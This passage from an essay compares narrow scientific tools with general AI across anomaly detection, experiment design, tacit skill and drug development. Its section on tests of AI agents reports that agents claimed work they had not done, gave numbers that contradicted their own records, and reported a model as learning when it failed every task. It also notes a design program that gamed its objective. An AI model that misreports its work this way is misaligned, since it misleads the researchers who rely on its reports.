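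This was a single result on a question that specialists had studied for years, and four of them had the time and background to read it. Those conditions won't hold for every proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how, two weeks later, Anthropic's models produced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. At one line per second, a person would need more than two working years to read it. To know that the theorem is true, people only need to read the statement and its definitions and let Lean check the rest. But this doesn't help them understand why it is true, and Aaronson wonders whether people will ever have time to digest so many results.

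### People and AI on the same task

In most experiments on people working with AI, a person checks a machine's answer and accepts or changes it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two at making decisions. They did better at creating something, such as a text or an image, though only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks.

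Combining people with AI helped when the people were better than the AI at the task, and hurt when the AI was better. This is probably because someone who is better at a task knows when to overrule the AI. Aaronson had this kind of experience in September 2025 (quoted in Willison 2025). He knew why GPT-5's answers to a research question were wrong, explained this to it, and got something useful after a few rounds. But a year later, he could not yet follow an AI's proof of his own conjecture.

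The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, but later ones with language models found the same problem. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who used GPT-4 scored 76% and those who didn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the public. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in under 35%, partly because they left out important details and partly because they didn't pick the right suggestion.

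Current models are much stronger, which probably weakens the rebuttal further. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, having a person review each answer improves the result on fewer tasks.

In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women, a narrow tool scored the mammograms of half the women for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these scans, and two read the riskiest. For the other women, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. In results published in 2025, radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the group with AI and did 44% fewer readings, with hardly any more false alarms. The trial shows that a narrow tool can save experts' time, as well as use it up, by showing them where to look. It doesn't show that radiologists improve on the tool, because it didn't test the tool alone.

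### When human integration is enough

People can integrate the outputs of narrow tools when there are few of them or when they are easy to check. A hospital can handle thousands of scans because a radiologist can read each one in a minute or so, and a proof checker can check a proof of any length. People do much worse when a tool produces hundreds of thousands of candidates and each takes days to check in a laboratory. Hiring more experts helps, but the burden of knowledge limits how many can judge results from several fields at once.

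General AI would not automatically remove the limit on how much people can check. If people insist on checking its conclusions, they will have as much to check as before, and perhaps more. It saves them time only if they trust it to check its own work. That trust requires evidence that the system is reliable, and a broad range of abilities is not enough to show this.

People and an AI coordinator can also share the work of integration. In SCION, built by Zheng and colleagues, a language model plans the work, calls specialised tools and agents, and reports back, while people choose the questions, set limits on risk and step in when results need interpretation. A laboratory could run such a coordinator as a bounded tool, with a fixed budget and a defined result to deliver. The coordinator would still benefit from breadth, because it would need to understand the outputs of many fields, but it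 wouldn't need to match the best scientists at everything or pursue goals of its own.

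## Noticing unexpected results

Someone who combines the outputs of several tools will sometimes get a result that makes no sense. Usually the cause is a mistake, but occasionally the result leads to a discovery. Defenders of general AI worry that narrow tools would miss these discoveries, because a tool detects only what somebody built it to detect.

An *anomaly* is a result that conflicts with what current theory or experience predicts. To benefit from one, a researcher has to:

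1. hold an expectation about what should happen;
2. register that a result deviates from it;
3. tell whether the deviation is a finding or an error;
4. explain it, before framing whatever new question it raises.

The argument for general intelligence rests mostly on two steps, noticing that a result is unexpected and ruling out error. Nobody can list every anomaly in advance, and almost anything in the world or the apparatus could cause a strange reading. Bisht and colleagues add that much of the relevant knowledge is tacit, since people learn it by doing and seldom write it down. An experienced researcher may see that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to say why.

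### Penicillin and the cosmic microwave background

In September 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming came back from holiday to his London laboratory and found mould on a dish of staphylococcus bacteria. The bacteria near the mould were dissolving. Historians think the mould spore more likely came from a laboratory downstairs, where a colleague grew moulds, than through the window, as in the popular story. Ronald Hare, who had worked in the same department, tried to repeat the accident and found that the mould has little visible effect on bacteria that have already grown. He concluded that a cool spell had let the mould grow before the bacteria did.

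Fleming was well prepared to notice the effect because in 1921 he had discovered lysozyme, a substance in tears and mucus that dissolves some bacteria. But he did little to turn penicillin into a drug. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford developed the drug more than ten years later.

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Labs in New Jersey, found that their antenna picked up extra noise wherever they pointed it, equivalent to a temperature of about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. They ruled out New York City, the antenna's joints and droppings from pigeons nesting in it as the source. Then a colleague told Penzias that physicists at Princeton were predicting faint radiation left over from the Big Bang.

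*Initiating and Replicating the Observations of Interactional Properties by User Studies* (2025) repeats the common belief that the Big Bang theory was completely unknown to Penzias and Wilson. Wilson had taken a cosmology course from Fred Hoyle and rather liked Hoyle's rival theory, but neither he nor Penzias had heard of the prediction. Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell Labs, had measured a similar excess with the same antenna in 1961, but it fell within his margin of error. Penzias and Wilson had a reference source cooled with liquid helium, so they knew much more exactly what the antenna should read. Their advantage over Ohm was a more precise expectation, not wider knowledge, and other specialists explained the excess.

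### Abduction, anomalies and serendipity

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the reasoning in the last step *abduction*. It starts from a surprising fact, C. If a hypothesis A would make C unsurprising, there is reason to suspect that A is true. This doesn't prove A, because other hypotheses might explain C equally well. Radiation from the Big Bang would explain the noise in the antenna, but so might pigeon droppings. Somebody has to think of the possible hypotheses and decide which to test first. Agrawal and colleagues assume that science will still need human judgment, including for this step.

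Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), argued that "anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm", the shared theories and methods of a field. The more precisely a field predicts its results, the more easily its members can see a deviation. Kuhn also thought that scientists are usually right to set anomalies aside, since every theory has some and most eventually go away. If he is right, specialists have an advantage in the first two steps, and the hard part is probably knowing which anomalies to take seriously.

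Luck can enter in different ways. In a 2018 paper on serendipity, or fortunate accidental discovery, Ohid Yaqub distinguished four types:

- *Walpolian*: researchers look for one thing and solve a different problem.
- *Mertonian*: they solve the problem they were working on, but by an unexpected route.
- *Bushian*: they have no particular problem in mind and solve one that already exists.
- *Stephanian*: they have no particular problem in mind and find something that solves a later one.

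A tool with a fixed target could produce the Mertonian type, because an unexpected method that works still raises its score. The other types require someone to notice that a result is useful for something else.

### Surprises in working laboratories

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year with leading molecular biology laboratories, recording their weekly meetings. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-wrote, analysed 12 meetings at three laboratories. Of the 417 results the scientists discussed, 223 (53%) contradicted their predictions.

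The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 unexpected results, suspecting, for example, the wrong incubation temperature. They followed up 154, and 84 happened again. For those 84, they now offered 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones. In interviews, they said they were cautious because they knew how often methods go wrong.

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar looked more closely at four meetings in one laboratory. Unexpected findings led to 176 exchanges between group members, compared with 23 for expected ones. The scientists ignored surprises mainly when the findings came early in a project and affected only a minor assumption. In a wider set of 16 meetings, only 2 of the 99 analogies the scientists drew came from outside biology, and they used both to explain something, not to form a hypothesis.

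These were successful laboratories in one field, so other scientists may be less attentive. But the results suggest that specialists routinely notice surprises, and that the broad knowledge they need is mostly of their own subject and its methods.

### What narrow detectors can register

Particle physicists need machines to notice unusual collisions for them. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second, and the experiments can keep only a tiny fraction of the data. In 2024 CMS, one of the two largest experiments, began using an *autoencoder* to help choose what to keep. This neural network learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary collisions. It reconstructs unusual ones badly, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score that doesn't require anyone to describe a new particle in advance.

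The LHC Olympics, a 2020 contest, tested many such methods. In one puzzle, the organisers hid 834 events involving an invented particle among a million simulated collisions. The best entry estimated the particle's mass to within 2%. Anomaly detectors have not yet found a new particle in real data, possibly because the data contain none that they could detect.

David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency trained a network to search almost 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. The search took two to three days. They then inspected the highest-ranked images themselves and found more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of them new to the scientific literature. Most belonged to known classes, such as merging galaxies, but a few dozen did not.

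So detecting a deviation doesn't require broad knowledge when the data come in a regular form. An autoencoder trained on photographs of ordinary culture dishes could probably have flagged Fleming's mouldy dish, along with any other mouldy dish.

Bisht and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers thought impossible. They argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern because it disagreed with the training data. That may be true of a model that predicts the most likely answer, but an anomaly detector flags patterns because they are unlike its training data. The delay in accepting Shechtman's result came from people who saw the pattern and explained it away. Linus Pauling, one of the most widely knowledgeable chemists of the century, insisted that the pattern came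 from ordinary crystals that had grown together.

### Generating anomalies from a theory

A program can also look for anomalies before anyone has observed them. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan's *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) does this for expected utility theory, which predicts that people choose the gamble with the highest average utility.

A known anomaly shows what they were looking for. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If *u* is the utility of money and *u*(0) = 0, the first choice implies

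*u*(3,000) > 0.8 × *u*(4,000).

The second implies 0.25 × *u*(3,000) < 0.2 × *u*(4,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives

*u*(3,000) < 0.8 × *u*(4,000),

which contradicts the first. No utility function fits both choices.

To find more cases like this, Mullainathan and Rambachan train an algorithm to predict choices from data. A second algorithm then proposes small sets of gambles, and the program fits the theory to the predicted choices using the permitted utility function that fits best. The search keeps changing the gambles to make this best fit as bad as possible. A related method gradually alters a gamble in ways that change the predicted choice but, under the theory, should not affect it.

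The researchers tried this on simulated choices by a person who follows a rival theory. The program recovered known anomalies and found new ones. When the researchers offered the new gambles to real people for money, the participants violated expected utility theory about as often as people do in the famous examples.

This is good evidence that a narrow program can handle the first two steps when a theory is precise enough to predict the result. The approach would be harder to apply in much of biology, where theories are often stated only in words. The predictive algorithm's mistakes can also look like anomalies, so people still have to run the experiment.

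### Sorting the flags

Suppose a detector examines a million events, of which ten are real novelties, and it catches 99% of the novelties and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary events. It will flag about ten novelties and 1,000 ordinary events, so only about one flag in a hundred is real. Catching every novelty would hardly change this. A second test that passed 99% of the real novelties but only 1% of the false alarms would leave about ten of each, provided its mistakes were independent of the detector's.

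Repeating a measurement removes random errors but not faults in the apparatus. Pigeon droppings would have produced the same noise every day. Dunbar's scientists still blamed the method for 33 of the 84 surprises that recurred. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the ability an AI would need here experimental troubleshooting. When an experiment fails, the system has to tell whether the hypothesis is wrong or the fault lies in the procedure, reagent, instrument or analysis.

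The strongest cases for broad knowledge come from this kind of troubleshooting. For years, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded odd bursts that resembled signals from deep space. In 2015 Emily Petroff and her colleagues traced them to microwave ovens at the observatory, which emitted the bursts when people opened the doors before the ovens had finished. A model of the radio sky would not include how people use microwave ovens.

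The Antarctic ozone hole shows how people can miss an unexpected result even after software flags it. NASA's software flagged the low satellite readings, although a popular story says it deleted them as errors. Scientists then compared the readings with measurements from the South Pole, which looked normal only because of a mistake at the ground station. British scientists were the first to announce the hole, in 1985.

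A general model can do some of this sorting without being a full general intelligence. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026), a narrow system flagged faults from sensor data, and a language model with no special training on oil wells accepted or rejected its classifications with 91% precision. The language model did much worse where different faults produced similar readings. For one type of fault, its first guess was right only 7% of the time.

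### Tests of general AI agents

In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents built on language models often ignored evidence that contradicted their expectations, even though language models should be well suited to sorting anomalies if the task needs broad knowledge.

Dunbar earlier gave students a simulated genetics laboratory in which the first hypothesis was wrong. According to Global Cognition, students who set out to explain the surprising results tended to find the real mechanism, while those who kept looking for support for the original idea never found it. In *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*, Ding and Li (2025) also used a simulated genetics laboratory, this time with a language model. The model failed to detect the anomalies in its results and was overconfident about its success.

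*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) analysed more than 25,000 AI agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of runs, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the steps of the agents' reasoning, including its own.

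*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) planted false results in simulated neuroscience studies. Many models did no better than chance at judging these results when shown them on their own, and some did worse during a long investigation. These models were also from 2025. The test is somewhat unfair because the agents saw only a written description of each result and couldn't inspect any instruments. Without a human comparison, it is hard to know how many of the false results anyone could have caught.

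Newer models have some of the same problems. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 runs by eight combinations of model and software, including one with Claude Opus 4.8. They found that agents generally failed to check their output against their findings. *Agon* (2026) gives an example from its own research system, which reported that a model was learning, citing a fall in its training error from 0.37 to 0.09, although the model still failed at its task every time.

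The best recent agents do better. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on open problems set by scientists, most of them from US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. But 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, while six of the nine agents had no papers that passed. Astra also graded the papers, which may have helped it. The check covers much more than anomalies, so it is only indirect evidence of how well agents notice them.

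Some agents have noticed problems that people missed. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that several agents found faults in the files and code their operators gave them, including two supposedly different benchmark files that were identical. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), agents ran a physical experiment and recognised that a model's accurate predictions were not yet enough to support their conclusion. They changed how they collected data but kept the same standard of evidence.

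Simple procedures also reduce several of the failures, which suggests that the agents often have the necessary knowledge but don't use it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave models descriptions of scans that contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening problem. GPT-4o mentioned the second problem 8% of the time when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and almost always when asked for all significant findings. People make similar omissions; in an earlier study, 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules missed a picture of a gorilla. In a test with 24 scenarios, a separate AI critic with an open-ended instruction caught every finding that the first model had left out.

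*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that agents never explicitly updated their beliefs when they only planned their work, but did when a protocol required them to record each hypothesis and the evidence for it. Ríos-García and colleagues are more doubtful about such fixes, because the software around a model accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success that they could explain. But they compared only two general-purpose designs.

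Narrow tools can help as well. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) hid patterns in tables of data and asked six recent models specific questions about them. The models correctly answered 83.8% of questions about faults in the data, but only 41.9% of questions about how one variable affected another. When the models also received summaries and fitted effects from ordinary statistical programs, their accuracy on the second type of question rose to 68%.

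## Designing and running experiments

Researchers who notice a surprising result usually need another experiment to find its cause. Designing one can mean choosing the next setting within a fixed procedure, such as a new temperature for the same reaction, or inventing a new kind of experiment. Narrow tools are already very good at choosing settings, so the case for general AI depends mostly on inventing experiments and on the practical skill needed to make them work.

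### Choosing the next setting

The usual method for choosing settings is *Bayesian optimisation*. Suppose a chemist wants the temperature that gives a reaction its highest yield. The program repeats four steps:

1. A statistical model uses the trials so far to predict the yield at every temperature, along with how uncertain each prediction is.
2. A rule scores the temperatures and picks the one most worth trying.
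3. A person or robot runs the trial.
4. The program adds the result to the data and updates the model.

One common rule scores each temperature by adding the uncertainty to the predicted yield. If the model predicts 70% at 80°C, give or take 2 points, and 60% at 120°C, give or take 15, the scores are 72 and 75. The program tries 120°C because the prediction there is less certain, and the yield could be higher than at 80°C. If the yield turns out to be 45%, the model lowers its predictions for nearby temperatures and the program searches elsewhere.

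*Self-driving laboratories* run this loop without people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* traces them to Eve, a robot that screened possible drugs and used each set of results to choose the next compounds to test. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten ingredients of a mixture that uses light to make hydrogen from water. Its best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with.

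Eve's predecessor, Adam, chose experiments to distinguish between rival hypotheses about yeast genes. If eight hypotheses are equally likely, three experiments are enough to find the right one, provided each rules out half of the remaining hypotheses whatever its result. Testing the hypotheses one at a time could take seven experiments.

In 2021 Benjamin Shields and his colleagues had 50 chemists and engineers compete against an optimisation program to find good conditions for a reaction, with 1,728 combinations to choose from. The people made better choices at first because they could draw on knowledge of chemistry that the program lacked. Each round consisted of five experiments, and by the third round the program was ahead on average.

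So choosing settings doesn't require general intelligence, though people still had to decide which ten ingredients and which 1,728 combinations the programs could try.

### Experiments that nobody had thought of

The physicist Mario Krenn has spent much of his career trying to get programs to do more than this. He began with quantum optics, where researchers use lasers, crystals and mirrors to make *entangled* photons, whose properties are linked in ways that classical physics can't explain. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes his account of an early program. The program used a description of how each piece of laboratory equipment changes light, combined the pieces into virtual experiments, and reported any that produced the kind of entanglement he wanted. When he came back after a week, it had found a solution that got past a limit he had imposed.

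Krenn and his colleagues then had to figure out how the solution worked. The program had overlapped the paths of photons from different crystals, so nobody could tell which crystal a photon came from. The physicist Leonard Mandel's group had used this trick in 1991, but nobody had connected it with making this kind of entanglement. The researchers published the idea in 2017. "We, the co-authors, just analysed what the computer has shown to us," Krenn recalls.

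When the researchers studied the program's results further, they found a link with graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Each photon path can be drawn as a point, and each crystal that emits a pair of photons as a line between two points. Each way for every detector to register exactly one photon then corresponds to a set of lines that touches every point exactly once. The researchers made this connection themselves, as the program had no concept of a graph.

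Experimentalists have since built several computer-designed setups, according to *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020). Later programs also made the designs easier to interpret. *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (2020) presents one such program, Theseus, which needs no training data and removes the unnecessary parts of each design.

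In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) applied the same approach to much larger instruments. A detector such as LIGO, in the United States, sends laser light down two 4-kilometre arms and measures tiny changes in their length as a gravitational wave passes. Such a detector can be laid out in more than 100 million ways with only ten mirrors and beam splitters, and each layout has its own continuous settings.

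To search this space, they designed a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, with adjustable distances and reflectivities. A perfectly transparent mirror is the same as no mirror, so changing the reflectivities can turn one layout into another. The smallest grid they describe has up to 187 adjustable values. Their program, Urania, started from thousands of mostly random grids, improved 1,000 of them at a time, and used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

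It found more than 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO, in simulation, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager's settings for each comparison. The best design for studying what happens after neutron stars merge was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it could detect such events 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space nearly 69 times as large.

These designs were far too complicated to build, so the researchers had to simplify and correct them:

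- Software removed every part that made little difference to the sensitivity.
- The researchers replaced some of the remaining parts with simpler ones, and in one design gave up half of the sensitivity to do so.
- They discovered that heat would cause unacceptable noise in the simplified designs, and ran the optimisation again with a minimum distance of 5 metres between parts instead of 10 centimetres.
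- They looked for familiar physics in what was left, and found known effects in new arrangements. In one design, light pushes on mirrors weighing only 10 grams and amplifies the signal a thousandfold.

They also had to stop the program from producing detectors that scored well but were useless. When they tested sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, it designed detectors that worked only at those frequencies.

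Nobody has built any of these detectors, and Krenn and colleagues say they still need to study how well the designs can be controlled and how much noise they would tolerate. Even so, the work is strong evidence that a narrow program can propose experiments that experts have missed. It also makes invention harder to distinguish from choosing settings, because the grid turned the question of what to build into a choice of 187 numbers. People invented the grid, and the program could only use the parts in it.

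Krenn and colleagues say this approach requires an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear objective. Much of physics and engineering meets these conditions, but most of biology does not, because nobody can simulate a cell well enough to test an experiment in the simulation.

General and narrow systems can also divide the work. In *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (2025), agents built on language models propose ideas from the literature, and a specialised design program tries to turn them into experiments. The agents set some of the goals that Krenn used to choose himself.

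### Tacit knowledge

Making an experiment work takes skill as well as a good design, and much of that skill is tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell."

The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in gravitational-wave research. Around 1980 a group in Moscow measured how long a piece of sapphire, a candidate material for detector mirrors, rings after being struck. Western laboratories could not match the results for about 20 years, and some doubted the Russian figures. A team in Glasgow succeeded after working side by side with members of the Moscow group. They learned details that nobody had thought worth publishing, such as how to grease the thread that held the sapphire.

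Narrow tools learn from data, and nobody had recorded these details as data. A tool trained on published measurements of sapphire would have learned nothing about the thread. A scientist in the laboratory can watch, ask questions and try things. Defenders of general AI therefore expect that only a system with similarly broad abilities, probably including a body, will pick up this kind of skill.

The difficulty also applies to general language models, which learn mostly from what people have written down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could help beginners with laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a biology laboratory without an instructor. A random half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the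 internet. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group also tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a skilled person's hands are doing.

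The trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones may help much more. It also tested beginners, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps a trained scientist, who already has most of the tacit skill.

Automating a procedure with a robot avoids part of the problem, because engineers have to specify every movement, which turns some tacit knowledge into instructions. The robot in Liverpool could work without tacit knowledge of its mixtures because people had already made the procedure reliable. Automation is worth the effort when a laboratory will repeat the same steps hundreds of times, but someone still has to get a new experiment working the first time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists tacit experimental understanding as an area where people still outperform machines.

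### General models and experiments

General models have made faster progress at design. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and ordinary computer code. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected candidates for testing. In laboratory tests with the protein company Onava, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) showed signs of binding, including at least one for each target.

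In a second test, GPT-6.2 rewrote the sequences of antibody parts that already bound to their targets, and about two thirds of the new versions still bound. This task is easier because the model started from sequences that worked.

RFdiffusion, a narrow tool from 2023, succeeded 19% of the time in its original paper, though this figure is only roughly comparable because the targets and selection methods differed. In a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, RFdiffusion 27.8%, and GPT-6.2 slightly less often than RFdiffusion. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 correctly predicted how small molecules attach to proteins about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L. It also lists Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 among the specialised models that helped with screening.

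This is good evidence that a general model can match narrow tools at tasks they were built for. Such a model could make the benefits cheaper by replacing many tools that someone would otherwise have to build. But the result doesn't show that protein design requires generality, because RFdiffusion was already designing proteins three years earlier and GPT-6.2 still relied on specialised help.

Agents can also run a whole study when it needs no laboratory. *Virtuous Machines* (2025), by Gabrielle Wehr and colleagues, describes a system of AI agents that designed three psychology studies about visual memory and mental imagery, collected data online from 288 people, analysed it for hours at a time and wrote up the results. The researchers judged the system's methods comparable to those of experienced scientists, but found weaknesses in how it interpreted theory. Recruiting volunteers online and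 showing them pictures on a screen takes almost no tacit skill, so psychology of this kind may be among the first experimental fields that general AI can take over from start to finish.

### One drug from target to approval

Medicine is the field where people most often say that general AI is needed, and most of the time in medicine is spent on experiments. The cancer drug imatinib, sold as Gleevec, turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a disease that usually killed people within several years into one that most patients can live with.

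In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford saw an unusually small chromosome in patients' cancer cells. In 1973 Janet Rowley used a new staining method to show that two chromosomes had swapped pieces. Researchers later found that the swap creates a faulty protein that keeps telling cells to divide, and in 1990 they showed that its gene causes leukaemia in mice. By then chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy were looking for a molecule to block such proteins, and in 1992 they made imatinib. The first patient took it in 1998, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2001.

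| Step | When | What better prediction could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | 1960–1990 | Little, because it depended on new ways of seeing chromosomes and genes |
| Designing the molecule | Late 1980s–1992 | Most of it, by predicting which molecules would block the protein |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1992–1998 | Some of it, by predicting harmful effects |
| Trials in patients | 1998–2001 | Little, apart from choosing doses and patients |
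| FDA review | Under three months in 2001 | Almost nothing |

The drug took about 13 years to get from the start of the chemistry to approval. If prediction had made the design instant and halved the time for cell and animal tests, it would still have taken about six years, and the remaining steps would have become the bottleneck. Some of the delay before 1998 came from the company's worry that too few people had the disease to make the drug profitable.

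A newer drug suggests that this estimate is reasonable. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung disease, and says it went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months. But the results of a 71-patient trial came out only in 2025, about four years after the company chose the candidate, and a larger trial still had to follow.

However, looking only at how long one successful drug takes to develop understates the value of prediction, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better prediction raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, even if the trials were no shorter. That increase could be worth more than a faster design stage.

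Fortune (2026) quotes Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, as saying that predicting a protein's structure solves "one maybe 1,000th" of the problems in drug discovery. He expects models trained on specialised biological data to solve the rest, because he thinks most general language models lack the necessary understanding of biology. His company uses specialised models, so he isn't neutral. But if there are about a thousand separate problems, building a narrow tool for each would be a very large programme.

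### Javorsky's case that intelligence is not the limit

The physician Emilia Javorsky argues in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) that neither kind of AI would be enough, because cancer research already has plenty of intelligence and lacks other things. She works at the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded and which campaigns against superintelligence.

Much of her argument is that cancer researchers lack the data they need. They have nothing comparable to the public archive of protein structures that AlphaFold was trained on. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she said the United States doesn't even have a shared national collection of the genetic data and scans that hospitals already produce. A tumour also changes over time and varies from one part to another, but most medical data come from occasional visits by people who are already ill.

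Biology imposes its own limits. Javorsky says that more than 90% of treatments that work in mice fail in people. Researchers may have to follow cancer patients for five or six years to learn whether a drug helps, and the number of patients they can enrol is limited. She contrasts biology with physics, where a program can start from known laws. This difference is roughly why Krenn's method works for detectors but would be very hard to apply to tumours.

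Institutions can block even treatments that work, such as new antibiotics. Doctors keep them in reserve to prevent resistance, and patients take them only briefly, so a company may earn too little to justify the cost of getting one approved. Some promising antibiotics never reach patients for this reason. More intelligence would produce more candidate drugs, but it wouldn't make them profitable.

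Part of Javorsky's evidence is weak. She cites an estimate that medical knowledge doubled every 73 days by 2020, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, and says that cancer deaths and drug approvals barely responded. But more published information is not the same as more intelligence, and people can't absorb most of it. The outcomes have also improved more than she suggests. The American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, although much of that came from people giving up smoking. The FDA approved about 25 new drugs a year in the 2000s and has averaged roughly 50 in recent years.

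She also compares the National Cancer Institute's budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she says private companies planned to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. Most of the $540 billion pays for computers that will do many other things, and little of it would have gone to cancer research otherwise. Her narrower claim is more convincing. She told IEEE Spectrum (*Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?*, 2026) that society underinvests in measuring biology and in large, high-quality datasets, and money spent on those would help any kind of AI.

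Javorsky supports narrow tools, such as programs that read mammograms or predict whether a drug will be toxic. But her argument applies to them as much as to general AI, since they work well where people have already collected good data. If she is right, a society that gave up general AI would lose less than Amodei thinks, but it couldn't expect narrow tools alone to cure cancer either.

### Whether general AI could remove the other limits

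Amodei replies that intelligence can work on the other limits too. His virtual biologist would invent better ways of measuring cells, and he argues that trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work. Standard statistics support him on the size of trials. Detecting an improvement in survival from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 patients in each group, while detecting an improvement from 50% to 90% takes only about 17. Imatinib's large effect helped it get approved so quickly. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took a high enough dose, usually within weeks.

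Size is only part of the problem. The results came quickly because leukaemia shows up in a blood test. Javorsky makes the same point about COVID-19 vaccines, which people often cite as proof that medicine can move fast. Infected people develop symptoms within days, and researchers had already worked on the underlying technology for more than a decade. Researchers could need many years to show that even a superb drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, unless they had an early measurement that reliably predicted who would become ill.

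Finding such a measurement is a scientific problem that AI can help solve. Javorsky herself wants AI to search for markers in the blood that would show sooner whether a treatment is working. She points to UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, and says ordinary machine learning on its data can already predict some cases of Alzheimer's a decade early. She and Amodei therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. She expects progress to come from narrow models and long-term data collection, while he expects a general system to invent instruments that nobody has thought of.

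A general AI might also help people design better institutions, but somebody would still have to adopt them. To address the antibiotic problem, the health service in England has paid the makers of two new antibiotics a fixed yearly fee since 2022, regardless of how much doctors use the drugs. Economists had proposed similar schemes years earlier, and carrying one out mainly required a government willing to pay.

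## Rare tasks and the attempt to cover them with many bounded tools

Research involves many small jobs besides forming hypotheses and running trials. Somebody has to rescue samples from a broken freezer, find out why a supplier's enzyme has stopped working, and explain a protocol to an ethics board. Each of these tasks is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they can make up a large share of the work. Defenders of general AI argue that nobody will build a separate tool for every task in this *long tail*, so only a system that can take on any task will cover them all. People make the same argument about rare situations on the road.

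### What research work consists of

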